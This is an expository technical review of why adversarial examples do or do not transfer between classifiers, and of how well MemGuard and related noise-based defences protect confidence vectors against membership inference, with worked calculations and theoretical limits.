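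Fragile features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because an attack can make examples that fool one model and almost no others. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made such examples by adding a second goal to a standard attack. Each step moved the image towards a chosen wrong label on one CIFAR-10 network while keeping the correct label on ten other networks of the same design. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network that the attack had not used.

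| Method and measure of size | Fooled the source | Gave the same wrong label on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, cap on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, cap on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard attack, cap on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, cap on total length | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Fooling the source model is therefore poor evidence that an example will fool any other model, even one with the same design and training data. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter mislabelling experiment with the non-transferring examples, the new network scored only 2.5% to 2.8% on correctly labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their account of transfer, since examples that contained no usable features also failed to transfer. Nakkiran and Ilyas and colleagues can both be right, because Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that all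 adversarial examples come from fragile features.

Nakkiran also showed how such weaknesses can arise from overfitting. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified images after changes of 0.01.

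Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common non-transferring examples are when no one makes them deliberately. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked how four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights, responded to the same change. They divided this response by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near zero means the change affected only the attacked network.

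On this measure, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.10 with a cap of 3/255, but only 0.2% did with a cap of 8/255. This suggests that small changes often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones mostly alter features that several networks use, which helps explain why a tight cap reduces transfer so sharply. For an adversarially trained network, the shift occurred at much larger caps, with 36.6% of successful examples still scoring below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

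The measure is itself based on transfer, so the low scores alone cannot prove that these examples contain no useful features. Crawford and colleagues therefore also tested the examples with small random crops, rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made not to transfer returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. New networks trained on the examples made not to transfer reached only about 8% to 11% accuracy on ordinary test images. The random transformations in OPS may help it transfer partly because they filter out adversarial examples that small image changes can undo.

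Transfer can also fail because two models rely on different features. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify every image correctly. After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other. The linear model failed under the usual small changes to the digit, and the quadratic model failed when one of the central pixels changed sign.

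They made the same point with a thought experiment in which two models use entirely separate parts of the input. A change made specifically to fool one will not affect the other, but a change made to fool a third model that uses the whole input might fool both. A model owner could try to exploit this by building a defence classifier that uses as much of the available evidence as possible.

### Mathematical bounds on transfer

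*TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that an adversarial example transfers between two models. Both bounds depend on the cosine similarity of the models' gradients and on the models' smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance in the input, so a linear loss has β = 0. The paper counts a targeted example as transferring only if both models classify the original input correctly and both give the perturbed input the chosen wrong label.

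In simplified form, the lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$$

where *S* with the line below is the lowest cosine between the two gradients at any input and for any label. The constants *C* and *k* depend on each model's error rate, its smoothness, the size of the change and how reliably the attack fools the source. The guarantee improves as the gradients become more similar. It requires similarity everywhere, though, and *C* can be too small for the bound to rule out a transfer rate of zero.

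The upper bound needs more assumptions. Both models must be β-smooth, neither gradient may be longer than *B*, and the change ε must be small enough to keep the denominator positive:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is each model's average loss on ordinary inputs, ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model assigns to the chosen wrong label before the attack, and *S̄* is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients.

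An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, the lowest loss on the wrong label is 4, *B* is 2, β is 1 and ε is 0.5. Then at most 4.9% of examples transfer if the gradients are at right angles everywhere, and at most 5.7% if they are identical. The limit is low almost entirely because the step is small and the models are accurate, and gradient similarity hardly matters. If ε rises to 1, the denominator becomes negative and the formula gives no limit. The bounds help identify what affects transfer, but a model owner could rarely use them to certify a transfer rate.

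Low gradient similarity prevents transfer only if the models are also smooth. Without smoothness, two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their boundaries zigzag closely around each other, so that a step across one boundary also crosses the other. *TRS* tests this by training groups of networks to have dissimilar gradients. Accuracy on digits under a standard direct attack was 0.0% with that goal alone and 93.0% when smoothness was added as a goal. This is indirect evidence about transfer, since smoothness also protects each network individually.

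### Theory since 2025

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that transfer depends on whether a change is made to the input or to a network's internal representation of it. The paper's theory considers two networks whose representations differ by an invertible matrix, so they hold the same information in different coordinates. A change to the shared input can harm both networks. A change computed on one network's representation harms the other equally only if their coordinates align, which has probability zero for arbitrary coordinates with two or more dimensions. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, noise on the raw input transferred but noise on representations did not.

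This is encouraging for protecting confidence vectors. The target classifier computes them, but the attack classifier takes them as input. The owner and the attacker see the same scores for the same classes, so noise added to those scores is the kind of change that can transfer.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) considers populations of models rather than single pairs. Its bound on transfer depends on how well an example works across the population of source models, and on how much that population differs from the population of receiving models. This gives a theoretical reason to craft examples on several varied models. The bound is less reassuring for a defender, because the defender's opponent chooses the receiving model.

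Better theory has not made it possible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer. Katzir and Elovici (2021) found it nearly impossible to do this reliably for an unseen model, according to the thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025).

Experiments from 2026 suggest that different explanations hold for different pairs of models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared where classifiers are sensitive to adversarial changes. The similarity between two classifiers was consistently positive when both were robust, but near zero when at least one was ordinary. Transfer followed the same pattern, which fits the idea that models share sensitive directions. Mamede and colleagues think that a shared backbone gives deepfake detectors similar decision boundaries near each image, while shared data lead even detectors with different designs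 to rely on the same features. This would explain why one of their attacks benefited most from a shared backbone and the other from shared pretraining and data.

### What to expect from attack classifiers

All of this research concerns classifiers of images or software, so applying it to membership inference is an extrapolation. The attack classifiers in the MemGuard tests receive only 8 to 100 scores, and most of them probably learn versions of the same rule, that high confidence means member. Simple thresholds that use only confidence work almost as well. If most attack classifiers do learn this rule, noise should transfer well among those that learned it from undefended scores, but should have no effect on a classifier that uses other evidence.

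A small calculation supports the optimistic half of this prediction. Suppose one attack classifier uses the top score of a ten-class confidence vector, and another uses the gap between the top two scores. Noise designed for the first lowers the top score by 0.09 and raises each of the other nine by 0.01, so the total is still 1. This shrinks the gap by 0.10. The best possible change of the same length would shrink it by 0.134, so the cosine between the two rules is about 0.75. If the second classifier's boundary is 0.15 away, noise designed for the first must have a length of 0.20 instead of 0.15 to cross it. This increase is small compared with the one in the earlier example, where the cosine was 0.3.

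Suppose a third attack classifier uses the gap between the second and third scores. The noise raised both scores by 0.01, so the gap is unchanged and the cosine is exactly 0. Making the noise larger would not help. A defence classifier that also used this gap might produce noise that fooled all three, as in the thought experiment of Tramèr and colleagues. No defence classifier can help against evidence that the noise must not change, such as whether the predicted label is correct.

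Confidence vectors contain few scores, so attack classifiers have fewer ways to differ than image classifiers do. With eight classes, the scores can vary in only seven independent directions, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.38, ten times the figure for digit images. With two classes there is only one direction, so at any given vector the gradients of two attack classifiers point in either the same direction or opposite directions. But when the classifiers do differ, the noise can push a member's scores strongly in the wrong direction and make the attacker's guess more accurate.

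The owner can make transfer more likely. Demontis and colleagues' results suggest using a simple, strongly regularised defence classifier, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest adding noise large enough to affect more than the quirks of a single classifier. The owner also has an advantage over someone attacking a hidden image classifier, because the defence and attack classifiers both take the outputs of the same target as input.

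The prediction is weakest for an attacker who trains on noisy vectors from a defended shadow model. The owner expected aligned gradients because both sides had learned from similar data. But this attacker's data include the noise, so the new classifier can learn any trace of membership that the noise leaves behind or introduces.

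## The case for protecting confidence vectors with transferred noise

A classifier that an attacker trains to recognise members has the same weaknesses as other classifiers, and the target's owner controls the confidence vectors it takes as input. Jia and colleagues based MemGuard on these two facts.

The case for transferred noise rests as much on limiting changes to the classifier and its outputs as on privacy. Most earlier defences train the target classifier differently to reduce overfitting, which can also change the labels it predicts. Jia and colleagues argue that changing even 1% of labels may be too much in finance or healthcare. MemGuard works on a finished model without retraining it, never changes a predicted label, and keeps the average change to the scores within a limit that the owner sets. These guarantees hold whatever the attacker does, but the privacy benefit is not guaranteed,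 because it depends on the noise also fooling the attacker's classifier.

*Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) extends the argument to other attacks that use classifiers, such as identifying an anonymous author from their writing style. Jia and Gong's earlier defence, AttriGuard, used the same approach to stop classifiers from inferring where app users lived. They did not aim for a guarantee against every attacker because the computing time needed to find noise that defeats the best possible attack grows exponentially with the number of values to protect. Local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data, does give a strong guarantee, but it needs more noise than misleading a classifier does, because it has to make any two original records almost equally likely to produce the same noisy record.

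### Training the defence classifier

The owner first runs the target classifier on its own training records and on similar records from outside the training set. The owner labels the resulting confidence vectors "member" or "non-member" and uses them to train the defence classifier *g*, a small neural network. For a confidence vector *s*, *g*(*s*) is the estimated probability that the record is a member. The owner knows which records are members, while most attackers have to learn from shadow models.

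The owner does not have to hold back real data to serve as non-members. Jia and colleagues also made artificial non-members by copying each training record and replacing each feature, with 10% probability, with a random value. On the one dataset where they tried this, MemGuard worked about as well as it did with real non-members.

### Why the noise aims for 0.5

Adding noise that made the defence classifier give the wrong answer would be a mistake, because an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse every answer. An attack classifier that was wrong 90% of the time would then be right 90% of the time. The owner could instead try to make every vector look like a member's, but some vectors would need more noise than the owner can accept.

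MemGuard tries to leave the defence classifier undecided. Formally, the owner looks for a random rule *M* for drawing the noise *n* that minimises

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{n\sim M}\left[g(s+n)\right]-0.5\,\right|$$

The rule must keep the same class's score highest, keep every score from going negative, and ensure that the scores still sum to 1. It must also keep the expected distortion within the owner's budget. Distortion here means the L1 norm of the noise, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores and ranges from 0 to 2. Because the total stays at 1, a distortion of 0.8 means that 0.4 of the probability has moved from some classes to others.

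The goal of 0.5 also changes what counts as a successful transfer. In the image experiments, a transferred example succeeded if the receiving model gave a wrong answer. Here, the noise succeeds if the attack classifier's answers no longer depend on which records were in the training set, even if some of those answers are correct.

### Phase I: finding the noise

Searching over every possible random rule would be impractical, so for each vector MemGuard either adds one particular noise vector *r* or adds nothing. Phase I searches for the smallest *r* that brings *g* to 0.5 without changing the label.

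The search changes the logits *z* instead of the scores. Softmax turns any logits into valid probabilities, so the owner can add any vector *e* to *z* and still get scores that are positive and sum to 1. The noise on the scores is then *r* = softmax(*z* + *e*) − softmax(*z*). The search minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L=\left|h(\mathrm{softmax}(z+e))\right|+c_2\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{j\neq l}(z_j+e_j)-(z_l+e_l)\Big\}+c_3\left\lVert r\right\rVert_1$$

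In the first term, *h* is the defence classifier's logit, which is zero exactly when *g* is 0.5. The second term is zero while the predicted class *l* keeps the highest score, and grows if another class overtakes it. The third term is the distortion. The weights *c*₂ and *c*₃ set how much the second and third terms count.

1. Set *e* to zero, *c*₂ to 10 and *c*₃ to 0.1.
2. Change *e* in steps of length 0.1 that reduce the loss. Stop when *h* has changed sign and the label is still correct, or after 300 steps.
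3. If the search succeeded, save *e*, multiply *c*₃ by 10 to penalise distortion more heavily, and start again from zero.
4. If it failed, use the last *e* that worked.

If even the first search fails, MemGuard releases the true vector, which preserves the label and stays within the budget but leaves the record unprotected. A successful search stops just after *h* changes sign, so the noisy vector lies slightly past the boundary. An attacker with an exact copy of the defence classifier could infer from this which side the original vector was on, so the owner should keep that classifier secret.

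### Phase II: deciding whether to add it

Phase II adds *r* with probability *p* and otherwise releases the true vector. If *r* brings *g* closer to 0.5, the probability is

$$p=\min\left(\frac{\text{budget}}{\lVert r\rVert_1},\ 1\right)$$

and if it does not, *p* is zero.

Suppose the target classifier returns (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for a record, and the defence classifier gives a probability of 0.85 that the record is a member. Phase I finds that returning (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) instead would lower this probability to 0.5. The label is unchanged, and the distortion is 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.56. With a budget of 0.28, *p* is 0.5 and the average of *g* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675, so the record still looks somewhat like a member. A budget of 0.56 or more would bring the average to 0.5.

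Suppose a less certain vector, (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), has a *g* of 0.3. Noise with a distortion of 0.34 would move it to the same point, (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). With the same budget of 0.28, *p* is 0.82 and the average of *g* is about 0.46. The noise reduces the gap between the two records on the defence classifier's scale from 0.55 to about 0.21.

This second case has a drawback for ordinary users. Most of their queries are about new records, for which the model tends to return less confident vectors, and the noise makes the model look more confident than it is. A doctor who relied on the scores could be misled even though the noise changed no labels.

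A tight budget also gives the least protection to the records that need it most. A vector of (0.991, 0.007, 0.002) would need a distortion of about 0.74 to reach the same point, so with a budget of 0.28 it would receive noise only 38% of the time.

### Why the same query always gets the same answer

If MemGuard made a fresh random choice for every query, an attacker who sent the same record many times would see two different vectors, one of them the true one. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the budget and the formula for *p*, and can calculate the distortion from the two vectors. With a budget of 0.14 and a distortion of 0.56, *p* is 0.25, so the vector that appears about three quarters of the time must be the true one.

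MemGuard prevents this by making one permanent choice for each record. It rounds the record's features, computes a hash (a fixed number that looks random) from the result, and uses the hash to generate a number between 0 and 1. It adds the noise only if this number is below *p*. The rounding stops an attacker from getting a new random choice by changing the record slightly.

Jia and colleagues accept that the attacker can calculate the random number, but point out that someone who sees only one vector cannot calculate *p*. The number alone is still informative. If it is 0.98, MemGuard adds noise only when *p* is above 0.98, so with a tight budget the attacker can be fairly sure that the vector is genuine. The owner could prevent this by including a secret key in the hash.

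### The original experiments

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on three datasets. Location contains the places that people visited, Texas100 contains hospital stays, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. From each dataset they drew four separate groups of records, with 10,000 records per group for Texas100 and 1,000 for the others. They trained the target classifier on the first group, gave the second to the attacker, and used the third as non-members for the defence classifier. They tested the attacks on the first group, as members, and the fourth, as non-members.

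| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 30 | 100.0% | 60.3% | 39.7 |
| Texas100 | 100 | 99.98% | 51.6% | 48.4 |
| CH-MNIST | 8 | 99.0% | 72.0% | 27.0 |

All three target classifiers were heavily overfitted, so their confidence vectors carried a strong membership signal that the defence had to mask. The next table shows each attack's accuracy before Jia and colleagues applied MemGuard.

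| Attack | Method | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Calls each record a member with probability 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Neural network | Learns from a shadow model's sorted vectors | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | Learns from the same vectors with decision trees | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| NSH | Learns from 30% of the real members and test non-members | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
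| Adversarial training | Neural network attack that also learns from noisy vectors | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Rounding | Neural network attack on scores rounded to one decimal | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |

NSH, named after its inventors' initials, uses the predicted label as well as the confidence vector. The last two attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker designed them with knowledge of MemGuard. In the adversarial training attack, the attacker ran Phase I on the shadow model's vectors and trained the attack classifier on both the original and the noisy versions. In the rounding attack, the attacker rounded every score during training and testing to try to remove the noise.

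Every attack became less accurate as the distortion budget grew. On Location, all of them fell to about 50% accuracy when the expected distortion reached roughly 0.8. On CH-MNIST, the NSH attack reached that level at about 0.3 and the others at about 0.7. Attacks trained on noisy vectors also failed, although the theory of transfer gave the most reason to worry about them.

The adaptive attacks were not very demanding, though. Rounding to one decimal turns (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is still far from the original (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The adversarial training attack used equal numbers of original and noisy vectors, while the real defence adds noise with a probability that depends on the vector and the budget. An attacker who copied both phases of the defence would have trained on more realistic data. *Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much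 weaker protection in re-evaluations with other attacks, which reached accuracies of 69.1% on Location and 74.2% on Texas100.

Jia and colleagues published their code with the following results for the neural network attack on Location.

| Distortion budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 73% | 69% | 62% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

These figures fit the design of Phase II. Suppose that noise reduces the attack to random guessing whenever MemGuard adds it, and has no effect otherwise. A budget of 0.3 removed 11 of the attack's 23 points above chance, which would mean that about half of the vectors received noise, with a typical distortion of about 0.6. A budget of 0.5 removed 18 of the 23 points, which would imply nearly the same typical distortion. On this reading, the noise works well when MemGuard adds it, and the budget mainly determines how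 many records receive it. At a budget of 0.3, about half of the records would be as exposed as before.

Jia and colleagues also compared members and non-members without using an attack classifier. They calculated the normalised entropy of each vector, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same score:

$$-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j\log s_j$$

where *k* is the number of classes. In the worked example, the noise raises it from about 0.35 to 0.83. With a budget of 1, the largest gap between the curves for members and non-members shrank from 0.27 to 0.11 on Location, from 0.41 to 0.05 on Texas100, and from 0.30 to 0.06 on CH-MNIST. This suggests that the noise removes a real difference between the two groups and does not just exploit a flaw in one attack. But entropy ignores which class is correct, so it cannot rule out a difference that an attacker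 who knows the true label could use.

### Evidence that the noise transfers

In the most direct test of transfer, Jia and colleagues varied the defence classifier and kept the attack the same. They trained defence classifiers with two, three and four hidden layers, and measured how well each protected the Location dataset against the neural network attack. All three gave similar results. None had the same layer sizes as the attack classifier, which was also trained on different records and on a shadow model's vectors. However, the test covered only one dataset, and all the classifiers were fully connected neural networks.

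The random forest attack tests transfer between different techniques. The defence classifier was a neural network, but noise crafted against it also reduced the random forest to random guessing on Location and CH-MNIST, which is consistent with what Demontis and colleagues found for forests.

A random version of MemGuard skips the search in Phase I. It replaces the confidence vector with random probabilities and moves the largest one to the predicted class, so the label stays the same. For the same average distortion, this version protected members less well than the crafted noise. The direction of the noise therefore matters, as it does for images, and MemGuard does not work only by making the scores less precise.

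### Comparison with other defences

Jia and colleagues compared MemGuard with five defences that change how the owner trains the target classifier:

- L2 regularisation penalises large weights.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.
- Adversarial regularisation trains the target to mislead a built-in attack classifier while it learns its main task.
- Model stacking combines three models trained on separate data.
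- DP-SGD limits each record's influence on training and adds noise to it, which gives a differential privacy guarantee.

Of the defences tested, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the neural network attack the most for any given average distortion of the scores. Model stacking also reduced the attack's accuracy to between 50.0% and 50.8%, but it changed 56.3% of the predicted labels on Location, 37.9% on Texas100 and 18.3% on CH-MNIST.

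This comparison favours MemGuard because it counts any difference from the undefended model's scores and labels as a loss. Half of the test records were members, and the undefended models labelled nearly all of those correctly because they had memorised them. A defence that reduces overfitting will mislabel some members, which counts as a loss even if the defended model is just as accurate on the new records that users send. Accuracy on new records would be a fairer measure of what users lose. The comparison also tested DP-SGD only with a noise multiplier of at most 0.2, which is too low for a strong privacy guarantee.

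The results still support MemGuard for an owner who cannot retrain a model or needs to keep its existing labels. They are much weaker evidence for choosing MemGuard when the owner is free to retrain.

### A related defence from 2020

*Use the Spear as a Shield* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar defence, AEPPT, at about the same time. It also trains a membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's and adds adversarial noise to the confidence vector. But the noise pushes the classifier's output towards the wrong answer instead of towards 0.5, and it changes each time someone sends the same query.

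For each query, AEPPT changes the scores in 100 small rounds. In each round, it finds whether raising or lowering each score would increase the stand-in classifier's error, then moves every score in that direction by the same random amount. It clips each score to between 0 and 1, but has no step that keeps the total at 1 or preserves the label. In the experiments, the target's accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, so labels rarely changed in a way that mattered, but AEPPT lacks MemGuard's guarantee that the label stays the same.

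Xue and colleagues gave the attacker half of the target's real training data, which is more than most attackers have. On CIFAR-100 images, AEPPT reduced the attack's accuracy from 58.7% to 50.3% with an average distortion of 0.26. On purchase records, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 50.6% with a distortion of only 0.087.

The distortion on the purchase data is much smaller than MemGuard needed on Location, but this is probably due more to the target classifier than to the defence. In an example printed by Xue and colleagues, nearly all of the ten scores shown are about 0.0094, while an even split between the 100 classes would give 0.01. If that vector is typical, the model's scores were almost equal to begin with, and very small changes were enough to hide the differences between them. Xue and colleagues could not reproduce MemGuard on their system, so they never compared the two defences directly.

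Tests on the purchase data add some evidence of transfer. The noise reduced attack accuracy from 67% to 51% for a classifier with a different structure, from 71% to 51% for one trained with a different loss function, and from 64% to 53% for one trained on different non-member data.

The adaptive attacks had mixed results. Adversarial training gave an attack accuracy of only 50.8% on CIFAR-100 but 62.9% on the purchase data. Xue and colleagues count the 62.9% result as a failed attack, although it is well above chance. Rounding the scores to three decimals gave 40.5% on the purchase data, which they also count as a success for the defence. But an attacker who reversed those answers would be right 59.5% of the time, which is the problem that led Jia and colleagues to aim for 0.5. AEPPT can bring attack accuracy to 50% on average if the owner chooses the right step size, but the right size for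 one attack may be too large or too small for another.

Fresh noise can also leak information about the true vector if the directions stay the same from round to round. Every answer to a repeated query then lies on one straight line through the true vector, and two answers would be enough to find that line. MemGuard avoids this by making one permanent choice for each record.

### Running costs and a timing leak

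MemGuard doesn't require the owner to retrain the target classifier, but the owner still has to train a defence classifier and run a separate search for every answer, as Zafar and colleagues point out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIGuard* that the search itself can reveal membership. The number of steps it takes differs between members and non-members, so an attacker who can count or time the steps gains evidence even if the noise hides everything in the scores.

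They discovered this while adapting MemGuard to encrypted predictions, where three servers run a model together without seeing the user's data or the model itself. An attacker who controlled one of the servers could count the steps directly. In an ordinary online service, the response time might reveal similar information. They solved this by running the same number of steps for every query. They also found that running 10 steps instead of the original 300 still kept the attacks close to 50% on CIFAR-10 images. The defence added about 1.1 seconds of computing time on a standard image network. These results from a separate group of researchers support the defence and suggest that an owner can remove the timing leak without making it much slower.

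### When attackers adapt

Jia and Gong call transfer "key to the success" of these defences, but they expect an arms race in which attackers adapt to the noise and owners improve it in response. For example, an attacker might learn to detect noisy vectors, and use a specially trained classifier for those and an ordinary one for the rest. This could work well against MemGuard when its budget is tight, because it then releases a mixture of noisy and true vectors.

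Attackers could also use classifiers that resist adversarial examples. Jia and Gong expect that large enough noise will still fool these classifiers, but with a greater loss in the usefulness of the scores. They suggest improving transfer by adding more noise or by crafting it on several defence classifiers at once. The image experiments support both methods, and crafting on several classifiers is more attractive to an owner because it does not require larger changes to the scores.

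The most an owner can do is return one fixed vector for each label, such as (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) whenever the prediction is "healthy", because the predicted class must keep the highest score. The scores would then reveal nothing beyond the label, even to a perfectly robust attack classifier, so an owner who accepts enough distortion can defeat any attack that relies on the scores alone. But the attacker would still see the labels, and *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) classes MemGuard among the "confidence-masking" defences, which leave labels unprotected.

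## The case that changing the scores cannot hide membership

MemGuard does not change the target classifier or its predicted labels, so the model remains just as overfitted. Song and Mittal argue, as does *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, that attackers can therefore still infer membership, even though the attacks tested by Jia and colleagues failed. Much of this argument needs no new experiments, because it depends on how the model's outputs differ between members and non-members, not on which attack is tested.

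### The most accurate possible attack

Take a test set in which half the records are members. For each record the attacker sees an observation *o*, which might be a confidence vector alone, or a confidence vector together with the record's true label. Let *P*(*o*) be the share of members that produce *o*, and *Q*(*o*) the share of non-members that do. An attack is then a set *A* of observations that the attacker labels "member". The attacker is right about members whose observation is in *A* and about non-members whose observation is not, so

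$$\text{accuracy}(A)=\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12\left(1-Q(A)\right)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(P(A)-Q(A)\right)$$

The attacker does best by putting into *A* every observation that is more common among members than among non-members. This makes *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) as large as possible, and its largest value is the total variation distance, or TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A\left(P(A)-Q(A)\right)=\tfrac12\sum_o\left|P(o)-Q(o)\right|,\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$$

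Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when members and non-members produce the same observations equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same one. Choosing at random between several rules does not help the attacker, because the resulting accuracy is an average of the rules' accuracies.

Suppose a model is confident about 70% of members, moderately confident about 20% and unsure about 10%, while for non-members the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. TV is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, so an attacker who uses only these three groups can reach at most 65% accuracy, however much computing power they have. They reach it by calling a record a member whenever the model is confident.

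Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, derive the same result for an attacker who knows every other training record. They show that the attacker's best possible advantage, meaning the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is exactly TV. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, extend the result to unequal numbers of members and non-members. They also point out that the failure of particular attacks does not prove that a model is private, because another attack may succeed. An upper limit on TV would cap the advantage of every attack.

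The limit is useful only if we restrict what counts as an attack. Otherwise, for any single trained model, a rule that contained the list of members would be 100% accurate, however little the model leaked. Aubinais and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the training sets the owner might have drawn. The examples below avoid it by letting the attacker's rule use only scores and labels, so the attacker cannot look a record up in a list.

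### Why fooling one classifier is not enough

MemGuard aims to make the defence classifier *g* output 0.5. Suppose that *g* uses only the largest score and outputs 0.5 when that score is 0.62. After the owner adds noise, every member's vector is (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) and every non-member's is (0.62, 0.19, 0.19), so *g* outputs 0.5 for all of them. A second classifier that compares the second and third scores finds a gap of 0.12 for every member and no gap for any non-member, so it is always right. TV is 1 even though the noise fully meets MemGuard's goal.

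The same problem arises in a less extreme case. If 70% of members and 30% of non-members receive the first vector, and the rest receive the second, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4 and the best attack is 70% accurate, even though the defence classifier still outputs 0.5 for every record.

An output of 0.5 seems reassuring because of what it means before the owner adds any noise. If *g* has learned its task perfectly, then on a balanced set

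$$g(s)=\frac{P(s)}{P(s)+Q(s)}$$

and a value of 0.5 means that members and non-members produce *s* equally often. But the owner trained *g* on vectors without noise. Once the noise moves other vectors to *s*, the mixture of members and non-members there can change, and *g* no longer measures it. A fresh classifier trained on the noisy vectors would.

Noise lowers TV only if it makes vectors from members and non-members coincide. The worked example from MemGuard's second phase shows that it can do this. Suppose every member's true vector is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), every non-member's is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), and the noise changes both to (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). If the distortion budget is at least 0.56, MemGuard always adds the noise, so all the released vectors are identical and TV falls from 1 to 0.

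With a budget of 0.28, MemGuard adds noise to 50% of the members' vectors and 82% of the non-members'. TV is then (0.50 + 0.18 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.5, so the best attack is 75% accurate. That attack labels a record a member only when it receives the true vector (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and it never mislabels a non-member.

Whether real vectors merge like this depends partly on the number of classes. With two classes, the confidence vector has only one free number, and *g* may be undecided at only a single value. With three classes, the vectors where *g* is 0.5 usually form a curve, and with 100 classes, a surface with 98 dimensions. MemGuard looks for a nearby point on that surface for each record, so records that start in different places will often end in different places. The two-point example proves that other classifiers are not guaranteed to be undecided when *g* is, but not that MemGuard's noise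 leaves a large difference in practice.

### The floor set by predicted labels

An attacker can also ignore the scores altogether. The gap attack calls a record a member if the target classifier labels it correctly, and a non-member otherwise. Its true positive rate is therefore the training accuracy, its false positive rate is the test accuracy, and on a balanced set

$$\text{gap attack accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}\right)$$

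*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* introduced the attack and proved that its advantage equals the train-test gap. A defence that never changes a predicted label leaves training and test accuracy unchanged, so it cannot weaken this attack, however large the distortion budget. Jia and colleagues reported both accuracies for each target classifier, so we can calculate the floor on the attack's accuracy. For Location, it is 50% plus half of the 39.68-point gap, or 69.8%.

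| Dataset | Train-test gap (points) | Gap attack, calculated | Best attack tested without MemGuard | Attacks tested with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 39.68 | 69.8% | 81.1% | about 50% |
| Texas100 | 48.39 | 74.2% | 74.0% | about 50% |
| CH-MNIST | 27.0 | 63.5% | 63.3% | about 50% |

The calculated figures could differ slightly from those of a measured attack, because Jia and colleagues calculated test accuracy on more records than they used to test attacks. Even so, on Texas100 and CH-MNIST, none of their attacks on the undefended model clearly beat a rule that needs one query and no training. Those attacks stopped working when their accuracy fell to 50%, but this rule, which is easier to use and at least as accurate, still worked.

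Both sets of figures can be correct because the gap attack needs the record's true label. Jia and colleagues define the attack classifier as a function of the confidence vector alone, so it cannot check whether the prediction is right. An attacker who also has the true label can do at least as well, because TV for the vector and label together is at least as large as TV for the vector alone. The reported 50% could therefore be accurate for attackers without the label, while those with it could still reach 69.8% on Location.

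Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, proved that if an attacker knows only the model's training and test accuracy and whether its prediction is correct, the gap attack is the most accurate attack on a balanced set of members and non-members. The proof uses Bayes' rule to show that, among the records the model labels correctly, the share of members is the training accuracy divided by the sum of the two accuracies. This share is above one half for an overfitted model. An attacker who sends several altered copies of a record can learn more from the labels, so the gap attack gives a lower limit on how much the labels leak.

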